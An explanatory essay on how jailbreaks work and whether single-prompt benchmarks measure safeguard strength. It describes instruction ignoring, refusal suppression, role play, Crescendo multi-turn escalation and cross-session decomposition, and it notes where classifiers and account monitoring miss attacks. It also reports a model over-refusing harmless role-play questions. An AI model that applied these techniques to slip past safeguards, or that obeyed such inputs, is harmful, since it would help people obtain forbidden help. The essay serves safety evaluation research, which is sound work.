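# Do single-prompt benchmarks still measure the strength of generative model safeguards?

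## How jailbreaks work and how benchmarks score them

A generative model is a program that writes text or code or creates pictures in reply to a request. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. Their developers forbid some kinds of help, such as instructions for making weapons or code for breaking into other people's computers. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from helping with forbidden requests. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

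Researchers mostly use benchmarks to assess how strong a model's safeguards are. These are fixed tests that anyone can run on any model and score in the same way. The usual kind is the single-prompt benchmark, a list of hostile prompts. The tester sends each prompt in a fresh conversation, reads the one reply, and counts how often the model complied. Real attackers can also hold a conversation, try again after a refusal, or split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Researchers therefore disagree about the validity of single-prompt scores, meaning how far they measure what people take them to measure.

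### Safeguards and how much text they cover

In refusal training, the developer changes the model itself by training it on forbidden requests and rewarding it for declining them. What the model then writes depends on everything in its context, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and all the messages in the conversation so far. A trained refusal can therefore, at least in principle, respond to how a whole conversation develops, but not to what the same person asked in an earlier conversation unless the product carries that information over.

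Developers place filters around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of them at Anthropic. The older system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. The second had no access to the prompt, so a user could define code words in the prompt and get a reply that looked innocent on its own. The newer "exchange classifier" examines the reply together with the conversation that led to it, while the model is still writing. Anthropic had testers attack both systems and counted the attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 to the newer one. The rate fell by about half, but two attacks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

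Checking whole exchanges takes more computing power, so developers do it in stages. In one of Anthropic's versions, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate one that needs more computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, decides whether to block the reply. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. If these classifiers detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply until a separate check clears it. These monitors miss some risky cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*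 (2026) reports that, on a deliberately hard set of risky examples, the monitors for the previous generation of models caught 94.8% of those in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity.

Many other developers use a guard model, such as Meta's well-known Llama Guard, which is a separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Somebody then has to choose whether the detector scores the latest message alone, the last few messages, or the full history. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, point out that researchers built and validated most jailbreak defences on isolated prompts. They also note that a single message lacks context, while the full history can make one bad message hard to detect among harmless ones. They tested the options with a detector that other researchers had designed for single prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B as the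 model and real user conversations as the harmless comparison, the detector separated harmful from harmless text best when it scored single messages, and did worse with longer windows. On a second model, it did best with the full history but barely beat chance at any setting.

Account monitoring has the widest scope. OpenAI's automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and accounts that cross a risk threshold may get closer automated or human review, after which OpenAI can restrict or ban them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparing for the Astra release, accounts the company rates as higher risk also get a model with a stricter refusal boundary and monitors that examine a longer span of activity. This monitoring works only to the extent that OpenAI can tell which conversations come from the same person. A business that builds a product on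 OpenAI's models can pass along an identifier for each end user, but without one, a single account may represent thousands of people.

In a July 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists much the same layers (classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring) and explains that it set the classifiers to block some requests it would rather allow. It calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attacks but also turns away more honest users, so an attack score means little without the refusal rate on ordinary work, which is the share of those tasks that the model declines.

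### Three techniques that fit in one message

A single-prompt attack, which many papers call "single-turn", is a jailbreak contained in one message. Three techniques are common, and a harmless example can explain them. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and forbids it to reveal the murderer. If a reader asks directly who the murderer is, the chatbot politely refuses.

In instruction ignoring, the user tells the chatbot to drop its earlier instructions and then makes the request. The developer's instructions and the user's message both reach the model as text, and the model has to learn in training which takes priority. If it learned that poorly, it follows the newer instruction. OpenAI tests for this under the name "instruction hierarchy", using automated attacks in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and reports 99.99% robustness for GPT-6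 Astra. That figure covers obedience to developers' instructions in general, which is broader than refusing dangerous requests.

Refusal suppression targets the wording of a refusal rather than the rule behind it. The message forbids apologies, disclaimers and other phrases that models usually use to decline. This works because a model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the usual openings of a refusal are forbidden, the model is more likely to open in some other way, and a reply that begins as an answer tends to continue as one.

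In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the chatbot to answer as a character, such as a gossiping librarian who has no secrets. This makes the request look like fiction, and much of the model's training pushed it to play along with harmless fiction. Widely shared role-play prompts also add detailed rules about how the character talks, so in practice they borrow from the other techniques.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is the first systematic comparison of jailbreaks that later papers still build on. It tested 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models available, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude with none. Refusal suppression raised this to 8 of 32 on GPT-4 and 5 of 32 on Claude. Reversing the rules so that the message invited an apology instead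 of forbidding it cut success to zero on both models. The attack therefore depended on the ban on refusal wording, not just on the presence of a list of odd rules.

Results for role play varied much more. Wei and colleagues took four popular role-play prompts from a website where users shared jailbreaks. On GPT-4, the four succeeded on 24, 17, 16 and none of the 32 requests. "Role play" evidently covers prompts of very different strength, which matters when ranking techniques. On Claude v1.3, three of the four never worked, and the fourth, which added another trick to the persona, worked on 3 requests. This is probably because Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role play. The training went too far, since Claude also refused a harmless test question when it was placed in these prompts. It also protected against little else, since at least one of the methods succeeded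 against Claude on every one of the 32 requests.

### The 2023 explanation

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and researchers still use their terms.

Wei and colleagues called the first failure mode "competing objectives." A chat model first learns to continue enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then to follow instructions, and then to refuse some of them. These aims can conflict, and an attacker can write a message that the model can refuse only by going against the other two. Refusal suppression is a clear example. The model has learned to follow instructions, so it obeys the harmless-looking rules about wording, and it has learned from pretraining to continue an answer once it has begun. Wei and colleagues doubted that making models larger would be enough to fix this. The formula that OpenAI had published for this kind of training penalizes straying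 too far from the pretrained model, so the trade-off is present even while the model learns to refuse.

The second reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in a form in which it never learned to refuse them. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way for computers to write data as a string of letters and digits. When both the request and the answer were encoded, the attack succeeded on 34% of the 32 requests with GPT-4. With the smaller, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, it succeeded on 3%, and 91% of the replies were neither refusals nor answers because the model could not make sense of the code. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they guard, since a filter cannot judge a message it cannot decode.

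Both ideas were hypotheses about models whose training data outsiders could not inspect, and Wei and colleagues said their confirmation was indirect. The reversed-rules test is decent evidence for the first. The second continues to guide research. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both and tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists one at a time. Wei and colleagues had already found something similar. Their combinations of simple techniques succeeded far more often than the individual techniques, and the best combination succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. The 2023 percentages describe models that have long since been replaced, so they should not be read as rates for current ones.

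### Attacks spread over a conversation

A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages in one conversation, and usually the attacker adapts it to the model's replies. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write one step of it as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $M$ is the model, $q_t$ is the attacker's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the model's reply, and $H_{t-1}$ is the list of all earlier messages and replies. A single-prompt benchmark covers only the first turn. At that point the list is empty, so $r_1$ depends only on $q_1$ and the system prompt, which the notation leaves out.

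From the second turn on, the model also responds to its own earlier replies, and the attacker can read each reply before choosing the next message. A researcher can test the first effect with a fixed script, but testing the second requires an attacker, human or automated, who reacts to the model's replies. Of the five methods that Zhang and colleagues compare, three plan their messages beforehand, though they may rewrite one that fails, and two compose each message during the conversation.

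The best known of the five is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) developed at Microsoft and described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with an innocent question on a related subject, then asks for a little more in each message, referring back to something the model has just written. With the publisher's chatbot, a reader would start with the novel's setting, move on to the characters the chatbot had mentioned, and keep asking for slightly more about one of them. If the chatbot refuses, the reader rewords the last question and resubmits it. No single message has to contain the full forbidden request, and the model supplies the more specific material.

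Russinovich and colleagues suggest that this works because models follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison is an intuition about the mechanism, not a finding. The practical advantage is clearer, because a filter that examines only the user's messages has little to catch.

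The researchers first tested the attack by hand, trying ten forbidden tasks on seven chat systems with at most four attempts per task. They succeeded on 69 of the 70 task-system pairs. In two of the 69, both on Google's Gemini, the model wrote the forbidden text but a filter then acted on the output, and the researchers confirmed the success by using a version without the filter. In those two cases the attack beat the model's refusal training but not the deployed product, a difference that is easy to miss when results are reported as a single percentage.

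### Splitting a task into harmless parts

A decomposition attack splits a forbidden goal into parts that each look harmless and then combines the answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same structure with a benign goal. Someone who wants to build a robot could ask separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. None of the questions rewords another or mentions a robot, yet together the answers provide much of what they need to build one.

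The final step of a decomposition attack happens outside the model under attack. If the attacker asks $k$ questions and gets answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the result is $z = C(x_1, \dots, x_k)$, where $C$ stands for whichever combines the answers, the attacker or a second model without safeguards. In an older, similar-looking attack, the attacker splits a forbidden request into fragments within one message and has the model reassemble and answer it, so the forbidden answer appears in the model's reply. In a decomposition attack, the forbidden answer might not appear in any reply, in which case a judge who reads the replies one by one would pass them all.

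If the attacker asks the battery, motor and sensor questions one after another in the same conversation, they all sit in the history $H$, and the model or a monitor could notice that they add up to a robot. This is also a multi-turn attack. In cross-session decomposition, the attacker sends the parts in separate conversations, through separate accounts or to separate models. Each part then starts with an empty history, so a safeguard that works on one conversation can check only a fragment. OpenAI includes this among the threats it plans for, describing users who combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools".

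Each part of a cross-session attack can have the same format as a single-prompt benchmark test, with one message and one reply in a fresh conversation. The benchmark would still not detect the attack, because it would score each reply separately and each would be an ordinary answer about batteries.

### One run of a benchmark

A single-prompt benchmark begins with a list of goals. For the publisher's chatbot, one goal could be "name the murderer in the third novel". The makers turn each goal into a prompt by asking directly or by wrapping the request in a technique such as role play. The tester sends the prompt and records the reply. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or another language model given written criteria.

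A judge has to classify each reply, and the chatbot might refuse, name the right character, name the wrong one, or say something unrelated. Wei and colleagues sorted replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers, and unclear replies. They did not check whether on-topic answers were correct, because they wanted to know whether the attack got past the refusal. By their rule, a wrong name counts as a success, though a judge concerned with what the reader learned would count it as a failure. The unclear group can be large. When they disguised requests to GPT-4 with a simple letter-shifting cipher, 22% of replies were refusals, 16% were on-topic, and 62% were unclear. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have given a success rate of 78%.

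The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge marks as successful. The two counts can give very different figures for the same replies. Suppose a benchmark tries five techniques on each of 40 goals, and 30 of the 200 attempts succeed. The ASR by attempt is 15%. If those successes fall on 20 different goals, the ASR by goal is 50%, because a goal counts as successful if any of its five attempts succeeds. Some developers report the complement instead. In its fixed-prompt jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the share of attacks that the model refused, so higher is better. OpenAI runs that test and its multi-turn jailbreak test without the classifiers and monitors that protect the model in use, so the figures reflect only refusal training.

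Now take a simpler invented benchmark with 200 separate goals, one prompt each and one try each. The judge marks 30 replies as successful attacks, so the ASR is $p = 30/200 = 15\%$. Another 200 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different number. The usual formula for the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 percentage points, which gives a range from 10% to 20%. If a second model gives in on 22 of the prompts, its ASR is 11%, and it looks safer. But the margin on the difference of 4 points is about 6.6 points if one treats the two results as independent, so the test has not shown which model is better. Comparing the models prompt by prompt, since both got the same list, would often narrow that margin. Otherwise the remedy is more prompts, and it is an expensive one: halving the margin takes four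 times as many.

Wei and colleagues ran their best attacks on a second set of 317 prompts and reported a 93% success rate on GPT-4, plus or minus 3 points, which is close to the 2.8 points the formula gives. The formula breaks down when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For the role-play prompt that never worked on Claude, they report 0% plus or minus 0, but 317 failures don't rule out success. A common rule of thumb for zero successes in $n$ tries puts the upper 95% limit near $3/n$, here about 1%. If no attack succeeds on a benchmark of 200 prompts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean many successful attacks on a service with millions of users.

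The margin is also valid only if the prompts are independent draws from a larger pool. The benchmark with 40 goals and five techniques breaks that assumption, because a model that complies with a goal once is more likely to comply with it again. In the worst case, its 200 attempts carry only as much information as 40, and the margin grows from 5 points to 11. It is also not always clear what the larger pool is. Wei and colleagues kept only prompts that both GPT-4 and Claude had refused when asked plainly. OpenAI filled its fixed test with prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it warns that those earlier models score badly on the test as a result. A margin of error describes how the score would vary across more prompts chosen in the same way. It doesn't account for the judge's mistakes or show how the model would respond if an attacker continued the conversation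 after the first refusal.

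## The case for keeping single-prompt benchmarks

The best argument for single-prompt benchmarks rests on what a bad score proves. Call the set of attacks that fit in one message $A_1$, and the set of everything an attacker could try, including conversations and split-up tasks, $A$. An attacker who is free to hold a conversation is also free to stop after one message, so $A_1$ is part of $A$, and

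$$\max_{a \in A_1} P(\text{success} \mid a) \le \max_{a \in A} P(\text{success} \mid a)$$

In words, the best attack of any kind works at least as often as the best one-message attack. If a single message gets the publisher's chatbot to name the murderer one time in five, no later test with longer attacks can show that the chatbot keeps the secret. A low success rate for single messages proves much less, because the best attack of any kind could still work often. The inequality compares the best attacks in each set, so it holds even if some models do worse on single prompts than in the particular conversations that researchers have tried.

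The argument also assumes that the judge is right and that the tester attacked the same system a real attacker would face. A product's filters may stop a reply that the bare model would have given, as happened twice in Microsoft's Crescendo tests. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filters. The safety index that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026) takes this into account. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers.

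Fixed tests are also cheap to run. A test with 1,200 prompts needs 1,200 replies and an automated judge, so testers can rerun it the day a new model version comes out. Human attackers find more weaknesses but are far more expensive. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, lists a competition in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to about two dozen models.

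Repeating the same prompts makes it much easier to spot a safeguard that got worse between releases. Suppose that after a chatbot update, failures on a fixed list of 200 prompts rise from 20 to 30. If each version had been tested on a separate sample of prompts, that rise would be within the margin of error. With the same prompts, the publisher can count how many results changed in each direction. Say 12 went from refusal to compliance and 2 went the other way. If the update had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would turn up only about 1.3% of the time. The publisher should also run the old version twice, since replies vary and some results change without any update. Improvised attacks don't allow this comparison, because no two conversations are alike.

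A shared test also stops developers from each choosing their own. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Developers who reported safety results mostly reported a narrow selection. In response, Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models and published the results.

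### Three benchmarks from 2024

HarmBench, one of those five, lists 510 forbidden behaviours and includes classifiers built to judge the replies. Researchers could therefore compare different attacks, and different models, under the same rules.

Before JailbreakBench, many researchers had not published the prompts behind their results, and some of the websites where users shared jailbreaks had gone offline. JailbreakBench required anyone who submitted results to publish their attack prompts, and it standardised the behaviours, the attacker's assumed level of access and the evaluation settings.

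StrongREJECT addresses the problem of judges that count every non-refusal as a success. In addition to checking for refusal, it rates how specific and convincing the reply is, so attacks that draw a reply with nothing useful in it score lower.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that each of these benchmarks used its own definition of harm, written for that study. A model's score before the attacks therefore can't be related to its result on any standard safety test, and the measured effect of the attacks is only as meaningful as the study's definition.

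### AILuminate and the resilience gap

MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium whose members come from companies and universities. Its main safety test, AILuminate v1.0, mostly uses hostile requests without any jailbreak technique. Each test is one message and one reply. According to MLCommons, the benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts in each language. Most grades compare a model's rate of unsafe replies with that of a reference model. "Good" means between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Poor" means more than three times. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which is under 0.1% unsafe replies. A small benchmark could hardly support that grade, because as a rule of thumb a tester needs about 3,000 prompts without a single failure to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

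The Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe, starts from 1,200 of the public prompts. The tester first sends each one unchanged, then rewrites it with a series of known jailbreak techniques and sends every version to the same model. If $s$ is the share of replies that the judge considers safe, then

$$\text{resilience gap} = s_{\text{baseline}} - s_{\text{attack}}$$

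A model that is safe 80% of the time on plain prompts and 60% of the time when those prompts are rewritten as attacks has a gap of 20 percentage points. The hazards, judge and grade boundaries stay the same in both conditions, so the gap isolates the effect of the rewriting better than an attack score alone.

Goel and colleagues sort attacks on text models into three classes. Template attacks put the request inside other text, such as a role-play scenario, a claim of special permission or an order to ignore earlier instructions. Encoding attacks change how the request is written, with a cipher, unusual characters or a language that is rare in safety training. Optimization attacks use a program to search for text that makes a forbidden answer more likely. Version 0.5 uses only templates and encodings, so it leaves out much of what a technically skilled attacker could do even in a single message.

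One language model with written instructions judged all the replies. When Goel and colleagues checked it on replies to attack prompts, it judged 17.1% of the unsafe ones safe and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones as unsafe. Its error rate on plain prompts must have been lower, because it flagged only about 20% of all replies to them. If the judge makes more mistakes on the odd-looking replies that attacks produce, those mistakes account for some of the gap between plain and attack prompts.

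Across 39 open-weight text models, the average share of safe replies fell from 79.9% without an attack to 60.1% under attack. All 39 scored lower under attack, as MLCommons reports, but four kept their grade, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. The grade boundaries in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the page of official results for text models, imply that the reference model gave unsafe replies to about 15.4% of the prompts. On that scale, the average model went from "Good" to "Fair".

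The benchmark also covers text with images, on a much smaller scale. The 400 prompts in this part pair a picture with a short question or statement, and the hazard appears only when the model puts the two together. Some attacks alter the words and others alter the picture. Goel and colleagues tried two techniques on five models, and the average share of safe replies fell from 83.3% to 58.0%, although one model did better under attack. One technique always worked on one model and never on another, so an average over five models is weak evidence of how a different model would do.

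The choice of techniques matters for text too. Every technique but the weakest cut at least one text model's share of safe replies by more than 30 points, while the weakest had almost no effect overall. The benchmark gives them all equal weight, so adding weak techniques makes every model look more resilient, even though an attacker would just use the one that works. Goel and colleagues accept this, and say that the grades don't assess risk because an attacker only needs to succeed once. MLCommons adds that v0.5 covers only English and single exchanges, and that the judge's error rates make it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

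### The October 2026 release

Version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Benchmark, released a year later, is smaller and text-only. Maple and colleagues used eight open-weight models, chosen mainly by number of downloads, and 264 plain prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. The results cover 11 attacks. A reply counts as unsafe if it gives information that someone could act on or, for most hazards, treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable.

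| Release | Models | Plain prompts | Safe replies, plain | Safe replies, under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.5, text | 39 | 1,200 | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 points |
| v0.5, text with images | 5 | 400 | 83.3% | 58.0% | 25.3 points |
| v1.0, text | 8 | 264 | 88.9% | 81.4% | 7.6 points |

Maple and colleagues warn against reading the text rows as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed between the releases. This weakens one of the main arguments for fixed tests, which is that they allow fair comparisons. Models can be compared fairly within a release, but when a benchmark changes to stay useful, its new results can't be compared with its old ones. Running some of the old models on the new version would make the results partly comparable again.

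The earlier finding that every model does worse under attack did not hold in the new release. Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The three smaller models did worse under the jailbreaks by an average of about 21 points, close to the v0.5 result. The average gap across all eight models was 7.6 points, so the average for the five larger ones must have been roughly zero. On those five, the usual one-message jailbreaks worked about as well on average as plain requests.

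Results for individual attacks varied widely around that average. Role-play and template jailbreaks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for the answer in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to override instructions and small wording changes all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the 11.1% for plain requests. I would put more weight on the 35.7% than on the average, since attackers can choose which attack to use.

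The gap can also mislead because it depends on how often a model fails without an attack. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe replies only 1.6% of the time (3 of 192), and the rate rose to 16.7% under attack. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.3% to 17.7%. The two hazards have similar rates under attack, so their gaps differ mainly because their starting rates do. Likewise, a model that refuses plain requests very well has more room to get worse, so the safer of two models can have the larger gap. This is why MLCommons grades models on their unsafe replies under attack and reports the gap alongside. Small gaps are also uncertain. With 264 plain prompts and a typical failure rate, one model's baseline has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, which is larger than the 3.3-point gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

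### Training on the test

Maple and colleagues suggest that the gaps may be negative because the models did not understand the disguised requests, the judge did not understand the replies, or the models recognized the jailbreaks. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

Recognizing a jailbreak is useful, but a model may recognize only its surface features. Suppose the publisher trains its chatbot to refuse any message that mentions a gossiping librarian. The chatbot will pass a benchmark that uses the librarian, but may still tell everything to a reader who invents a talkative butler. It will also refuse a reader who wants the librarian to recommend a book. Testers can check for this by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks, as Wei and colleagues did with Claude in 2023. MLCommons is considering separate tests for refusals triggered by a jailbreak's form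 and those triggered by the request inside it. The index from Artificial Analysis covers part of the problem by also scoring how often models answer harmless requests on the same subjects, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything.

Published prompts make shallow training easier, whether a developer trains on them deliberately or they end up in the training data with other text from the internet. A developer can also tune a model to score well with a published judge. JailbreakBench's openness made its results easy to reproduce, but it also exposes the benchmark to these problems. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, an assessment of benchmarks which found that most public ones have almost no longevity.

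Keeping prompts secret helps only partly. MLCommons withholds the attack prompts for both releases, but it built them from AILuminate's public practice prompts and from techniques already in circulation. It plans to move to the private prompts. Testing a hosted model also means sending the prompts to the company that runs it, which could keep them. This is one reason v1.0 leaves out closed models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the systems most people use. Another is that terms of service may forbid such tests. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, but it does test closed models.

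### Scores near the ceiling

Even a secret test stops being useful for ranking models once nearly all of them pass. Gray Swan's chemical-weapons test, which mixes single-prompt and multi-turn attacks, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for its GPT-6.2 Sol. On a list of 200 prompts, rates like these would produce about 3 failures for Astra and 5 for Sol. It would take around 1,700 independent attempts on each model just to shrink the margin of error to the size of the difference between the two rates.

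Saturation is mostly a problem for testing the strongest models. In Gray Swan's November competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the strongest model to 11.4% for the weakest, and an ordinary benchmark could distinguish those two. The models in the MLCommons tests are even further from the ceiling. A fixed test can therefore still identify weak models long after it can no longer rank the strong ones.

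A rising score may also reflect something other than better safeguards. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far safety benchmarks simply track general ability. They put the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a table $B$, with one row per model, and standardized each column. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, and gave model $i$ the score

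$$c_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the table. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on $c$ with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A test of recognizing everyday moral considerations had a correlation of 82%, higher than the 67.5% average between pairs of ordinary ability tests. The correlation for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, was −67%, so more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a general gain in ability as progress on safety.

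For robustness, they found that scores on static tests tended to rise with general ability, while scores against adaptive attacks followed it less closely. This supports the suspicion that a more capable model can score better on a static test even if its safeguards are no stronger. But the failures that a static test finds are still real, and a low correlation with general ability would not make a benchmark good.

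Greater capability can also raise or lower a model's score on jailbreak tests. A more capable model may recognize a disguised request and refuse it, or it may be the first model able to read the request at all, as GPT-4 was with Base64. Maple and colleagues suspect that some encoding attacks had low success rates in v1.0 because models failed to understand the prompt. They recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, and Ren and colleagues ask the makers of new safety benchmarks to publish the correlation between the two.

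## The case that safeguards must be tested in conversation

An attacker can read each of a chatbot's replies and decide what to try next. If the publisher's chatbot refuses to name the murderer, a single-prompt benchmark records the refusal and moves on to the next goal, while a determined reader would ask again differently. Many researchers therefore argue that single-prompt scores only measure protection against attackers who give up after one message.

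Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, a paper about training a model to write multi-turn attacks, describe an attack as a sequence of $T$ messages:

$$Q = (q_1, q_2, \dots, q_T)$$

In an attack of $T$ prompts, the judge scores only the reply to the last prompt. A single-prompt attack is "simply a special case", with $T = 1$. Defenders of single-prompt benchmarks rely on this relationship when they say that a bad score is informative. But a good score covers only attacks with $T = 1$, so it does not show that the safeguards withstand longer attacks.

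It doesn't follow that longer attacks usually work better. Feng and colleagues ran several published attacks on 520 harmful goals, with one try per goal. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the single-prompt method ADV-LLM succeeded on 63.7% of the goals and the multi-turn method Crescendo on 35.2%. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded on only 6.7% and Crescendo on 48.5%. Their version of ADV-LLM was trained on a close relative of the Llama model, which probably explains its uneven results. A tester using only ADV-LLM would have rated GPT-4.1-mini much safer than Llama, but using only Crescendo would have reversed the ranking.

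Developers often do refusal training on short exchanges, and some train against published single-prompt attacks, which can make the resulting scores misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. Several of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. As few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test got past two of these, but an adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

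The automated attacks in that study searched for one effective piece of text and did not build up a conversation. The study is therefore better evidence against testing with fixed lists of attacks than against testing with single messages. Most single-prompt benchmarks have both limitations.

### Scale AI's human testers

The best-known evidence for conversational testing came from Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack four defences, using 240 of the forbidden goals in HarmBench. Most of the testers had already tested at least three leading models before release. They worked through a chat window without access to the model's internals, and each had 30 minutes per goal. If the first tester only partly achieved the goal, a second started from scratch. A third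 did the same if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. An attack counted as successful only if human review and then GPT-4o confirmed it.

All four defences were modified versions of Llama 3 8B, without filters or guard models around them. RR and Cygnet disrupt the internal activity associated with harmful text. LAT trains the model to behave well while the trainers disturb its internal activity, and DERTA teaches it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. Li and colleagues ran six automated single-prompt attacks on three of the defences. They could not run these attacks on Cygnet, a closed product, so they quoted its developers' results. The table gives the share of goals on which each kind of attack succeeded.

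| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 70.4% |

The study became known for human success rates above 70% against defences that automated attacks broke at single-digit rates. That description fits LAT and Cygnet, but not RR, which resisted the human testers on nearly half the goals, or DERTA, which had already done badly against automated attacks. The change in ranking is arguably more important for anyone choosing a defence. Cygnet looked stronger than RR under automated attack, but human testers broke Cygnet more often. Differences in setup could explain part of this, since Cygnet's developers may have used a different system prompt.

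Scale published 537 of the successful jailbreaks, which contain 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation. About 92% of the successes on HarmBench goals took more than one message. Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, and newer models have since replaced it, so the percentages don't show how current systems would do.

### More time and more tries

The comparison can be criticized as unfair, because up to three skilled people worked on each goal, with half an hour each and no limit on messages, while the automated attacks stopped at their default limits. The gap between the two columns therefore reflects the attackers' skill and how many attempts they were allowed, as well as the number of turns. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about multi-turn attacks in general, which may succeed more often simply because they search more possibilities.

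Li and colleagues accept much of this and warn against a one-to-one comparison. But they also held human attacks to a stricter standard of review, and two of the automated methods could use the model's internals, which the testers never saw. The programs also had plenty of tries, if each query counts as one, but the human testers had a better idea of what to try next. One of the six programs, GCG, usually makes 512 queries to the model at each of 500 steps, as Nasr and colleagues note. That comes to 256,000 queries for one short piece of text, far more than a person could make in half an hour.

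The number of tries also matters a great deal. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an automated single-prompt method called Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 15.1% of HarmBench goals with one try and 93.5% with 50. Their own multi-turn attacker succeeded on 79.8% with one try and 96.8% with five. A benchmark limited to one message and one try underestimates the danger partly because it excludes retries, and adding turns is only one way to correct the underestimate.

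*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) put Scale's successful conversations into single messages and found that they worked about as often on GPT-4o and several other models of the time. Scale's testers may still have needed a conversation to discover what would work, even when a later attacker could send it all in one message. A benchmark written in advance would not contain those messages.

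### Learning from refusals

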